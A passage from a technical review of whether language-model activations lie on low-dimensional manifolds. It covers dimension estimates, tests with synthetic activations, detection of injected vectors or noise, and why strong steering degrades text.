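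*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports values for six smaller models. The table also includes a maximum-likelihood estimator, which resembles TwoNN but uses more neighbours. Both peaks exclude the embedding layer.

| Model | Numbers per activation | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Final layer, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
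| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peak TwoNN estimates of dimension are between 1 and 3 per cent of the available dimensions. Taken at face value, a dimension of 20 in a space of 4,096 would mean only about 0.5 per cent of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the set.

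When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus, the dimension of the activations stayed low throughout the network and the peak nearly disappeared. If grammar and meaning kept the dimension low by ruling out most sequences of words, shuffling should have raised it. The estimates also rose during training. The peak therefore seems to come from what the model has learned to compute from meaningful text, and a low dimension alone doesn't show that activations are natural.

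A layer's estimated dimension also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) measured Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The number of worked examples in the prompt made little difference in early layers, but the estimates diverged from the middle of the network onwards. The last layers had a lower dimension when the activations grouped more clearly by answer.

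### Why a low estimate may not mean a thin set

Nearest-neighbour methods assume that neighbours are close together, which is hard to achieve in many dimensions. If 10,000 points fill a d-dimensional cube evenly, the spacing between neighbours is about 10,000^(−1/d) of the cube's side. That is 1 per cent in two dimensions but 63 per cent in 20. Reducing the spacing to 10 per cent in 20 dimensions would take 10^20 points, whereas Mabrok had about 1,800 activations per layer.

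Dimension estimates are too low when there are too few points. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested estimates on sets of known dimension and found that the shortfall grows sharply with the true dimension. An estimate of 20 may therefore come from a set with considerably more dimensions. The similar peaks in Mabrok's six models could partly reflect their similar sample sizes.

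Activations can give a low dimension estimate without lying on a low-dimensional manifold. They could instead form an elongated cloud, as in the smooth account. For example, a Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions could have a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in all the others. The narrow directions together would separate two points by only about 0.09, while even nearest neighbours in a sample of 10,000 would be more than 1 apart in the ten wide directions. A nearest-neighbour method would therefore give an estimate of about 10 or a little less, although the cloud extends in every direction and has no edge.

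Schulte and Rügamer's results fit this interpretation. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, they compared the estimated dimension with an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. Both rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, in a very similar pattern. They conclude that the estimates describe the spread of variance rather than the dimension of a manifold.

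They also argue that the rise in early layers can't be a rise in true dimension. Almost every part of a neural network is a Lipschitz function, so it can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Such a function can bend or flatten a curve but can't turn it into a surface. The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from layer to layer.

This argument is convincing when the next layer depends only on the measured vector. It is weaker for the last token, because attention adds information from all the earlier tokens. The dimension of the last token's activations can therefore increase even though the dimension of the whole sequence's activations can't, just as sums of points from several different lines can fill a volume, so a rising estimate for a single token isn't necessarily an error.

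Schulte and Rügamer point out that the standard definitions of intrinsic dimension assign zero to any countable set, including the set of activations that prompts can produce. Strictly, then, natural activations have dimension zero at every layer. A useful estimate of their dimension must state the scale at which it applies, because separate points resemble a smooth surface only at a coarse enough scale.

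### Evidence against one smooth manifold

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) give the best-known evidence against a single manifold in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. For every token in the embedding table, they counted the other tokens within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold that curves only gently, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly.

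The test rejected the hypothesis of smoothness at about one token in a thousand: 68 of 50,257 in GPT-2, 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B. One real exception would rule out a manifold that is smooth everywhere, but a set with so few exceptions could still be smooth almost everywhere. The test can't confirm this, because failing to reject the hypothesis at a token doesn't show that its surroundings are smooth. Sharp curvature, rather than a lack of smoothness, could also explain some of the rejections.

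Robinson and colleagues also argue that the dimension varies too much from token to token. At small radii, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens had a dimension of 20 or less, while the median was 389. But *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) traces most of the high values to a few unusually short vectors. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from any vector near the origin. The short vectors are therefore the nearest neighbours of thousands of tokens. Each of these tokens is almost equally far from all the short vectors, so the ratio μ is close to 1 and the estimated dimension is very high.

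When Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' method on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, the median dimension was 507. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings reduced the median to 41 and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 from 82 per cent to zero. Formal rejections fell only from three tokens to two. In a separate measurement, scaling every embedding to the same length lowered the typical dimension as much as removing the short ones did. Equal lengths are arguably more relevant, since the model's first block also normalises its input. The extreme variation in dimension was mostly an artefact, but a few irregular tokens remain.

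Embeddings also aren't typical activations, since they contain no information about the surrounding text. Mabrok accepts that embeddings violate the hypothesis but argues that activations from the first block onwards lie on one smooth, connected manifold. The evidence is that the two dimension estimates agree from there on and that the local curvature is low. But both measurements compare each activation only with its neighbours, so several separate smooth pieces could pass the same tests.

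### Clusters, pieces and sparse combinations

There is more direct evidence that the set of natural activations consists of separate pieces. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, collected activations for nouns at the end of Wikipedia excerpts. Each sample had 10,000 activations and included between one and 10,000 different nouns. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, each noun's activations formed a separate cloud, and almost all of a token's nearest neighbours shared its noun. The clouds overlapped more in later layers. By the end of the model, in samples with many different nouns, only 20 to 40 per cent of a token's nearest neighbours shared its noun, which is still far above chance.

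A small neighbourhood therefore measures how one word varies with its context, and a large one measures how different words are arranged. With n nouns and N activations in total, the farthest neighbour must come from another noun's cloud once the neighbourhood size k reaches N/n, which is 400 for 25 nouns. The estimates changed at the predicted point in every model Osman and colleagues tested. Estimates were lower within a single word's cloud than across many words, but both peaked in the middle layers.

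This can reverse a comparison. At k = 128, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in ordinary text. There are thousands of nouns but only a few dozen prepositions, so the method compared different nouns with one another but compared each preposition only with other examples of itself. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

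The weekday circle shows the same effect of scale. If the 49,678 excerpts that Gupta and colleagues collected were evenly divided among the seven days, each day would have about 7,100. For a Monday excerpt, a method that compares the 64th neighbour with the 128th would stay inside the Monday cluster and measure how Monday excerpts differ from each other. It would need neighbourhoods of about 7,100 excerpts or more to detect the circle. Even if activations filled the gaps between the days, the circle would be a local manifold, with one coordinate for the day. It would lie in the small part of activation space that the model uses for sentences ending in a weekday, and other kinds of text could have local manifolds of quite different shapes.

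The pieces could also differ in dimension, which can make an average misleading. If half of the activations lie on a 5-dimensional piece and half on a 50-dimensional one, the average of ln μ is (1/5 + 1/50)/2 = 0.11, and TwoNN gives 9.1, which is the dimension of neither piece. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* found large differences of this kind when it counted how many coordinates of an activation the model needs to keep its prediction nearly unchanged. Eight were enough for 34 per cent of tokens, but 39 per cent needed more than 128. Rare tokens generally needed more than common ones. These counts depend on the model's response as well as on geometry, but they show that an average can be a poor guide to any one token.

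Sparse features would produce a third kind of structure. If three perpendicular features are never negative and at most one is present at a time, the possible activations form three rays that meet at the origin. Each ray is one-dimensional, but together they span three dimensions, and the set isn't smooth at the origin. If a model has 100,000 features and 25 are present at a time, each choice of 25 gives a flat piece with 25 dimensions. There are about 10^100 such pieces, and together they can span all 4,096 dimensions.

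Such a set is thin near most of its points, but no single smooth manifold describes it. A nearest-neighbour method would also be unlikely to find the 25 dimensions, because two activations in a sample would almost never have the same 25 features if the features occurred independently. The word clouds are also consistent with sparse combinations, since activations for the same word probably share many features. We therefore can't determine from the dimension estimates whether the natural set consists of curved local manifolds, sparse combinations or both.

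### A model that generates activations

Instead of choosing a shape in advance, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a second network to generate activations. They collected one billion from web text, all from the middle layer of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and did the same for one with 8 billion. Their network is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. During training, they mix a real activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

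z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε,

and the network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, they start from pure noise (t = 1) and follow the predictions backwards in small steps until t = 0. The largest version for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model it describes.

They compared 50,000 generated activations with real ones by their Fréchet distance,

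‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Two finite samples of real activations also differ slightly, which sets a floor. The table gives the distances for the best generator of each model and for reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder.

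| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Generated activations | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The generated activations are closer to the real ones than the SAE reconstructions are, even though the SAE starts from real activations and the generator starts from noise. The generator's excess over the floor is less than a fifth of the SAE's for Llama 1B, but more than three quarters for Llama 8B.

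However, the Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations would have a distance close to the floor, even if the real set consisted of clusters, curves or thin sheets. The distances show that the generator reproduces the overall shape of the real distribution, but not that it has learned any finer structure.

Luo and colleagues also tested how well Llama 8B predicts text with reconstructed activations. They mixed each real activation with an equal share of noise, removed the noise with the diffusion model, and put the result back into Llama for every ordinary token. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions, so the diffusion model preserved more of the information Llama uses for prediction. But the diffusion model starts from a noisy copy of the real activation, while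 the SAE reconstructs it from a few features, so the two reconstructions aren't based on the same information. The result also doesn't show that activations generated from pure noise would work equally well.

A network can generate realistic activations even if natural activations don't lie on a manifold, although Luo and colleagues describe theirs as learning one. For example, people's heights and weights fill a two-dimensional region rather than lying on a curve, and a simple Gaussian can still generate plausible pairs. A diffusion model can learn either kind of distribution, and neither the Fréchet distance nor the added loss measures the dimension of what it has learned.

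A more direct test for finer structure would be to repeat the noise removal using only the mean and covariance of natural activations. This method would keep most of the signal in directions where activations vary widely and shrink it where they hardly vary. If it also raised Llama's loss by only about 0.05, the elongated cloud would explain the result. A much larger increase would show that the diffusion model has learned structure that a Gaussian lacks and that Llama's later layers depend on.

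## How does a model treat activations that no text would produce?

The later layers of GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Qwen models process synthetic activations differently from natural ones, even when the synthetic ones come from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The models therefore respond to structure that the Gaussian lacks. Mishra and colleagues proved that almost no altered activation exactly matches one that a prompt produces, so an exact match is too strict a standard. It is more useful to ask which properties an activation must share with natural ones for the later layers to treat it the same way.

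### Building activations from features

If a natural activation is a sum of a few features, adding up SAE features should give a convincing imitation of one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took the last token's activation after the first block, used an SAE to find its active features, and replaced each feature with another at the same strength.

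In the simplest recipe, they chose the replacements at random. In the frequency-matched recipe, they chose replacements that were active about as often in ordinary text as the originals. In the structured recipe, they matched frequency only for the strongest feature, and each of the other replacements had the same cosine similarity with the new strongest feature as the original had with the old one.

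They then pushed natural activations towards each kind of target and noted where the last layer's activation changed fastest. They compared the results with those for natural targets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Target of the push | Mean length at the fastest change | KS, by length of push | KS, by fraction of the way |
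|---|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Frequency-matched | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Random features | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

When each push was measured by its length, the structured targets behaved most like natural ones, which suggests that the angles between features matter. But structured targets also lie closer to the starting activation than frequency-matched ones, and this distance affects where the change occurs. When each push was measured as a fraction of the distance to its target, random features did slightly better than structured ones, while Gaussian targets still behaved differently. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that SAE features capture something a Gaussian misses, but weaker evidence about which of their statistics have to match.

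Giglemiani and colleagues pushed natural and synthetic activations towards Gaussian points and recorded how far each could go before the last layer's activation had moved by 20 units. Natural activations had the flattest plateaus. The plateaus around structured activations resembled those around Gaussian ones, and those around frequency-matched activations were even steeper. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference. None of the methods for making synthetic activations controlled which features tend to occur together, which may explain part of it.

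They measured distances in the last layer because KL divergence can produce a plateau by itself. KL divergence gave a step-shaped curve even when they perturbed the final activation, which no later layer could correct. Some of the flatness in KL measurements may therefore come from the conversion into probabilities. Their own results cover only one layer of one small model.

### Following a circle through activation space

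Finlayson and colleagues compared natural and synthetic activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved each activation x around a circle centred on the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (cos θ · x̂ + sin θ · u).

Here x̂ is the activation scaled to length 1, and u is a unit vector, usually random, at right angles to it. This extends the norm-matched rotation from the earlier experiments to a full circle. Straight lines worked poorly because activations far out on a line are very long. In a model that normalises its inputs, the layers add nearly the same vector at every point there, so the far ends of the line reveal little.

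The researchers sent every point on the circle through one or more layers, f, which gave a closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). They took two measurements along it:

norm growth = ‖η(θ)‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖ and speed = ‖dη/dθ‖.

Norm growth is above 1 where the layers lengthen the activation and below 1 where they shorten it. Speed measures how far the output moves when the input turns by a small angle. The higher the speed, the further apart the layers spread neighbouring points.

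If the layers did nothing, the residual connection would pass the circle on unchanged, and the speed would equal the activation's length everywhere. A basin in these experiments is a stretch of the circle where the speed is low compared with the rest. Unlike points around a strict attractor, points in a basin don't necessarily move closer together in absolute terms.

They made three kinds of synthetic activation, each of which keeps different properties of natural ones:

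- **Norm-matched activations** have random directions. Only the mean and variance of their lengths are natural.
- **Shuffled activations** take each coordinate from a different natural activation. Every coordinate keeps its natural range of values, but the correlations between coordinates disappear.
- **Gaussian activations** keep the mean and all the correlations, but no structure beyond them.

### Natural activations grow while many synthetic ones shrink

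Natural activations sit in a region of modest norm growth, with higher growth on both sides. In several layers they also lie on a small peak in the middle of this region. The pattern appeared in all the models, except in some early and late layers.

Norm-matched activations fell outside such regions, which is unsurprising because their direction is not special. Gaussian and shuffled activations fell inside the low-growth region but not on the small peak, except for a very slight peak in Qwen. In many layers, they became shorter.

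Shortening is unusual because it requires a layer to add a vector that points partly opposite to the activation. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 3. If the two are at right angles, the sum has length 10.4. The sum is shorter than 10 only if their cosine similarity is below −0.15. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in either direction, so −0.15 is almost ten times the usual size. Differences in length between natural and Gaussian activations can't explain the shortening on their own, because extra length brings the growth ratio closer to 1 but not below it.

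The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well norm growth separates natural from synthetic activations. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation has higher norm growth than a randomly chosen synthetic one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. For example, if three natural activations have growths of 1.03, 1.05 and 1.08 and three synthetic ones have 0.95, 0.98 and 1.04, the natural one is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

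The table shows the results for Gaussian activations, which are harder to recognise than shuffled ones at most layers.

| AUROC of norm growth, natural against Gaussian | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Median of the reported layers | 0.897 | 0.928 | 0.830 |
| Last reported layer | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.478 |

With 128 activations of each kind, there are 16,384 pairs, and a value of 0.983 means that about 280 of them are in the wrong order. The best-layer values are somewhat inflated because each is the highest across 13 or 15 layers, but the medians show that the separation doesn't depend on picking the best layer.

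These results count against the simplest version of the elongated-cloud account. If only the mean and covariance mattered, the layers would lengthen natural and Gaussian activations by similar amounts. But norm growth only measures how a few layers change a vector's length. A model could shorten an activation and still continue the text sensibly, so the results don't show that the model fails on Gaussian activations.

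### Borders between natural activations

For a single activation at a single layer, speed was less informative than norm growth. Natural activations lie in a low-speed region with peaks at about 90 degrees on either side, but synthetic activations have similar profiles.

On a circle drawn through two natural activations and followed through several layers, the speed usually rose to a peak between them, called a velocity barrier. Two Gaussian or two shuffled activations usually shared one low-speed region with no barrier between them.

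The toy layer that replaces a position t between two activations with 3t² − 2t³ illustrates the effect of a barrier. Its speed is 6t(1 − t), which is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. Points near either end therefore move closer together, and points near the middle move farther apart. A layer that left t unchanged would have a speed of 1 everywhere and no barrier.

The researchers then took 128 new pairs of natural activations and used the height of the barrier as a score, with 0 for pairs that shared a region. The score separated natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.963 for Llama, 0.984 for OLMo and 0.938 for Qwen, and from shuffled pairs with an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.996.

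This extends to newer models the sharp borders that Janiak and colleagues had found between natural activations. It also adds a comparison with synthetic activations, which they hadn't checked for borders. The layers separate two natural activations, which usually carry different information, but treat the space between two Gaussian activations as a single region, even when the two are just as different numerically.

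Finlayson and colleagues interpret the low-speed regions as basins that attract activations. Sparse features with thresholds would also explain the barriers. Along the path between two natural activations, some strong features fall below their thresholds and others rise above theirs, so the output changes quickly somewhere in between. A Gaussian activation's length is spread over many weak feature readings. If few of them reach a threshold at either end of the path, few features switch on or off along it.

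Both explanations require natural activations to have structure beyond their covariance, but neither requires them to lie on a thin, smooth manifold. In maps of the sphere through three natural activations, the basins were packed side by side within one hemisphere. This fits a patchwork of regions better than a thin manifold surrounded by activations on which the model fails.

### Do synthetic activations become more natural?

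If later layers correct unusual activations, a synthetic activation should gradually behave more like a natural one. Finlayson and colleagues inserted sets of 128 synthetic activations at different layers and tracked how their norms grew through the rest of the model. The average growth moved towards the natural value as the activations passed through more layers. Norm-matched activations first grew very fast, then very little, and then approached the natural rate. In an example from Llama, a norm-matched activation entered a low-growth region almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached the small peak where natural activations lie.

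The middle layers are better than the last for detecting this change, because growth there still differs clearly between newly inserted Gaussian activations and natural ones. At the last reported layer of Llama and Qwen, growth is nearly the same for both, so similar growth there doesn't show that an activation has moved.

Some of the change could also happen without any correction, because the outputs that the layers add gradually outweigh the original vector. Synthetic activations get shorter, which suggests that the layers also remove part of the original, but the growth curves don't show how much of the change comes from removal and how much from dilution.

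The experiments also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many of the published profiles are averages over 20 activations or 128 pairs, which can hide individual exceptions. The AUROC values are less affected because they are based on comparisons of individual cases. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one word in slightly different contexts.

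In many tests, they removed the text before the token to isolate the feedforward layers, leaving only the marker that opens the sequence. The norm-growth profiles looked similar when they kept the text. But some forms of correction depend on context. Patrawala and colleagues counted how often a layer clearly opposes the one before it. In long Wikipedia documents, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text, and they found no such opposition at the opening marker in Llama. Tests without context may therefore not capture all of the correction that happens in ordinary use.

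### Do displaced activations return to where they were?

An activation can become more natural without recovering the original. For example, one that should mean "Monday" could end up as a natural activation for "Tuesday". A synthetic activation has no original to return to, so testing for recovery requires starting from a natural activation and perturbing it.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They computed the two directions in which activations from all layers vary most and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10, over the plane they span. They then replaced the activation at a chosen layer with each grid point in turn and followed the result through the next 12 attention and MLP steps.

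The preprint and the conference version of the paper give different readings of the test. In the preprint, recovery was best after displacement at layers 7, 15 and 23, and poor at layers 0 and 31. In the conference version, activations displaced at layers 0 and 7 moved back towards their starting points, while those displaced at later layers moved in consistent directions but not back. Layer 7 is the only one at which both versions report recovery. The poor result at layer 31 isn't surprising, since it is the last of the model's 32 layers and leaves almost no room for recovery.

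The method also makes recovery hard to interpret. Each grid point sets the activation's values along only two directions, and the other 4,094 independent directions take their average values, so the replacement erases nearly everything specific to the prompt. An activation can return to its old place in the plane without regaining any of that information. Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary and say that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to smaller changes.

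Hahami and colleagues found better evidence of recovery in the same model, where they measured concept vectors gradually fading. But they added those vectors to intact natural activations, so their result shows that later layers can reduce an added disturbance, not that they can restore an activation that is missing most of its information.

### Can a model tell that its activations are noisy?

A model might detect an unusual activation even when the activation doesn't harm the output. Researchers have tested this by asking models about their own activations, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded.

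Hahami and colleagues added a concept vector to the activations of a sentence and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought. With a strong injection at the first layer, the score for "yes" rose relative to "no" in 97 per cent of cases. But the same injections raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the vector had made the model more likely to say "yes" in general. At the highest strength, the odds of "yes" increased about 25-fold for both kinds of question.

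Questions about location avoid this problem, because a general preference for "yes" doesn't favour one sentence over another. In these tests, the model could find a sentence with an injected concept vector and say which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83 per cent accuracy. It could do either only when the injection was in the early layers. When the researchers injected a concept vector into one of five sentences at layer 2, each of the 32 attention heads in Llama's next layer increased its attention most to that sentence.

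Fornasiere and colleagues used random noise instead of concepts. Their eight models could identify which of two sentences had noisy activations, at noise levels that hardly affected their answers to simple questions. The two sentences in the location test were identical, so the wording gave no clue. Every model reached about 80 per cent accuracy or more once the noise was strong enough.

The researchers checked several other explanations:

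- **A preference for the disturbed sentence.** If the models always chose it, they would have failed half of the simple questions, in which the undisturbed sentence was often the right answer.
- **A preference for "yes".** Shown a single sentence without noise, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest Gaussian noise in its range, most models did so at least 95.9 per cent of the time. The same noise didn't make them say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no" more than 17.1 per cent of the time.
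- **Less probable text.** The models didn't generally assign lower probabilities to the words of the disturbed sentence.

Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that a model may track how far the disturbed activations are from the expected manifold, but another of their results suggests that distance alone doesn't explain what models can detect. Most models got better at telling dropout from Gaussian noise when the prompt included labelled examples, and three averaged above 75 per cent accuracy. Qwen3-32B could tell them apart after one pair of examples even when both disturbances were strong, so it wasn't only comparing a strong disturbance with a weak one. The activations evidently carry information about the kind of noise as well as its amount.

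Near the end of the first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3.1 32B began to learn to locate noise in its activations. Its checkpoints could answer simple questions about two sentences well before they could identify which of the two had noisy activations, so this ability isn't a by-product of learning to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Why does a single random vector go unnoticed?

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found almost the opposite for single random vectors. They showed three models a list of ten tokens and added a vector to the activation of one token or none. Each model had to name the position or answer "none". The table gives the results with the digits 0 to 9 as labels.

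| Model | Concept vector located | Random vector located | Any position named after a random vector | Any position named without a vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

The random vectors were three times as long as the original activation in Qwen, six times in Llama and five times in Gemma. Adding a vector perpendicular to the activation turns it by 72 degrees if the vector is three times as long, and by 81 degrees if it is six times as long. Each token's activation therefore pointed close to a random direction, yet the models named a position no more often than without an injection, apart from a negligible difference in Qwen.

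Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond specifically to concepts and don't have a general detector for unusual activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports this with a yes-or-no question. Concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, but random vectors of the same length raised it by only 0.24 points.

Different models can't fully explain the conflict with Fornasiere and colleagues, because both studies tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments differ in several other ways, however:

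| | Fornasiere and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the disturbance | Every attention and MLP output | Residual stream after one early layer |
| Tokens affected | All of a sentence, usually about 15 | One |
| Random draws | New noise at each place and token | One vector |
| Possible answers | One of two sentences | One of ten positions, or "none" |
| Choice of strength | Set for noise, separately for each model | Set to make concept vectors easiest to locate |

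The amount of noise is probably the most important difference. Llama has 32 layers with two outputs each, so disturbing 15 tokens takes 960 noise vectors. If each leaves a weak trace of the same kind, the combined trace grows 960-fold, while random variation grows only about 31-fold, the square root of 960. A disturbance too faint to detect at one token could then be obvious across a sentence. Consistent with this, Fornasiere and colleagues found that shorter sentences made the task harder, although most models still reached 90 per cent with only three tokens.

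Zou and colleagues also gave the later layers more opportunity to absorb the vector. They added it once, after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen, which left at least 31 layers after it. The other study added noise at every layer. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, since noise added only in the first third of the layers was slightly easier to locate than noise added in all of them.

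Because the models could answer "none", their overall accuracy can hide weak evidence that they detected the random vector's position. With balanced positions, a tenth of the positions a model named would be correct by chance. Llama named a position in 24.9 per cent of trials and was right in 6.7 per cent of all trials, so 27 per cent of the positions it named were correct, compared with 25 per cent for Qwen. Gemma was never right. Llama and Qwen therefore had some information about where the vector was, even though they rarely reported it. Similarly, in the other study, OLMo 3.1 32B often answered "neither" at low noise levels, although that wasn't one of the options.

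Geometry also predicts that a single random vector will be harder to notice than a concept vector, because very little of it lies along any one direction that later layers read. Zou and colleagues increased the concept vectors' advantage by selecting the 300 concepts that the models located best, along with the layer and strength that suited concept vectors. Random vectors might be easier to locate at other layers or strengths.

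A direct test would add a random vector to one of two tokens and make Llama 3.1 8B choose which token was changed. The experimenter could then perturb more tokens, first with copies of the same vector and then with new random vectors. To keep the strengths comparable, they could set each one as a multiple of the median activation length at the chosen layer, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does for random and concept vectors. If accuracy rises only with new vectors, the model is probably combining many independent signals. If copies work equally well, the number of perturbed tokens matters more than whether the vectors differ.

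## Does leaving the natural set explain why strong steering spoils text?

Later layers process synthetic activations differently from natural ones, but that doesn't show that unusual activations lead to bad text. Strong steering does lead to bad text. When Luo and colleagues added a strong vector for positive sentiment to Llama 8B, the model continued a sentence about childhood by writing "I was a very good student" three times in a row. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the same behaviour in the prompt.

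Weak steering does much less damage than strong steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a strength of 1 in either direction lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only a couple of percentage points, while large strengths made open-ended text worse. The usual explanation is that a strong vector moves activations off the natural manifold, where later layers can't process them properly.

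### The explanation as a testable claim

As steering strength rises, the activation moves further from where it started and contains more of the concept, and the original content makes up a smaller share of it. The manifold explanation attributes the damage only to the distance between the steered activation and the natural set.

If leaving the natural set explains why strong steering spoils text, three predictions follow. Two activations that are equally far from the set should produce similarly bad text, whichever direction they moved in. Moving an activation a long way along the set should do little harm. Returning a steered activation to the set should restore fluency, even if the concept remains.

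### A formula fitted to the damage

*Why Steering Works* turns the explanation into a formula. For each question, the researchers prepared two well-formed answers, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = ln(P₊ / P₋) and utility = ln(U / (1 − U)), with U = P₊ + P₋.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. Preference is then 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0001, preference rises to 3.40 and utility falls to −5.77. The model then favours the concept more strongly but is less likely to give either answer.

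In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference first rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength m and then levelled off. Utility peaked near m = 0 and fell on both sides. The paper describes both curves with a validity factor D(m):

preference = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β′ · D(m) + b′

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p).

m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is supposed to meet the manifold, and L and p set how quickly validity falls beyond that point. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.2 at m = 4. The product m · D(m) is then 0.8, 1 and 0.8, so beyond a certain strength, more steering no longer strengthens the preference.

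The curves fit well, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. But the researchers never measured the distance to the manifold. They chose m₀, L and p to match the observed damage, so a good fit shows that the damage follows a smooth curve with one peak, not that distance causes it. In some cases a small push raised utility, and the researchers suggest that the unsteered activation may not have been exactly on the manifold. This account is hard to refute because it can place the manifold wherever performance is best.

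Normalisation alone gives a formula of the same kind. If the steering vector v is at right angles to the activation h, normalising h + mv multiplies the original component by

1 / √(1 + m²‖v‖² / ‖h‖²).

This is D(m) with m₀ = 0, L = ‖h‖²/‖v‖² and p = ½. A reading along the concept's direction becomes (αm + β) times the same factor, as in the formula for preference. If v isn't at right angles to h, the peak shifts to a non-zero m₀. A model that normalises its activations and reads features by inner products could therefore produce similar curves without any manifold. The paper lets p vary, so its best fits needn't have p = ½, but a high R² is consistent with both explanations.

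The utility measure U covers only the two prepared answers, so a fluent answer in different words also lowers it. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from the model phrasing the concept differently rather than from incoherence.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) sets a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the displacement in each principal direction by the standard deviation of natural activations in that direction. A displacement of 2 counts as 2 where the standard deviation is 1, but as 20 where it is 0.1. Plotting text quality against this distance for several kinds of vector would test the manifold explanation more directly than plotting it against m.

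### Curved and straight paths

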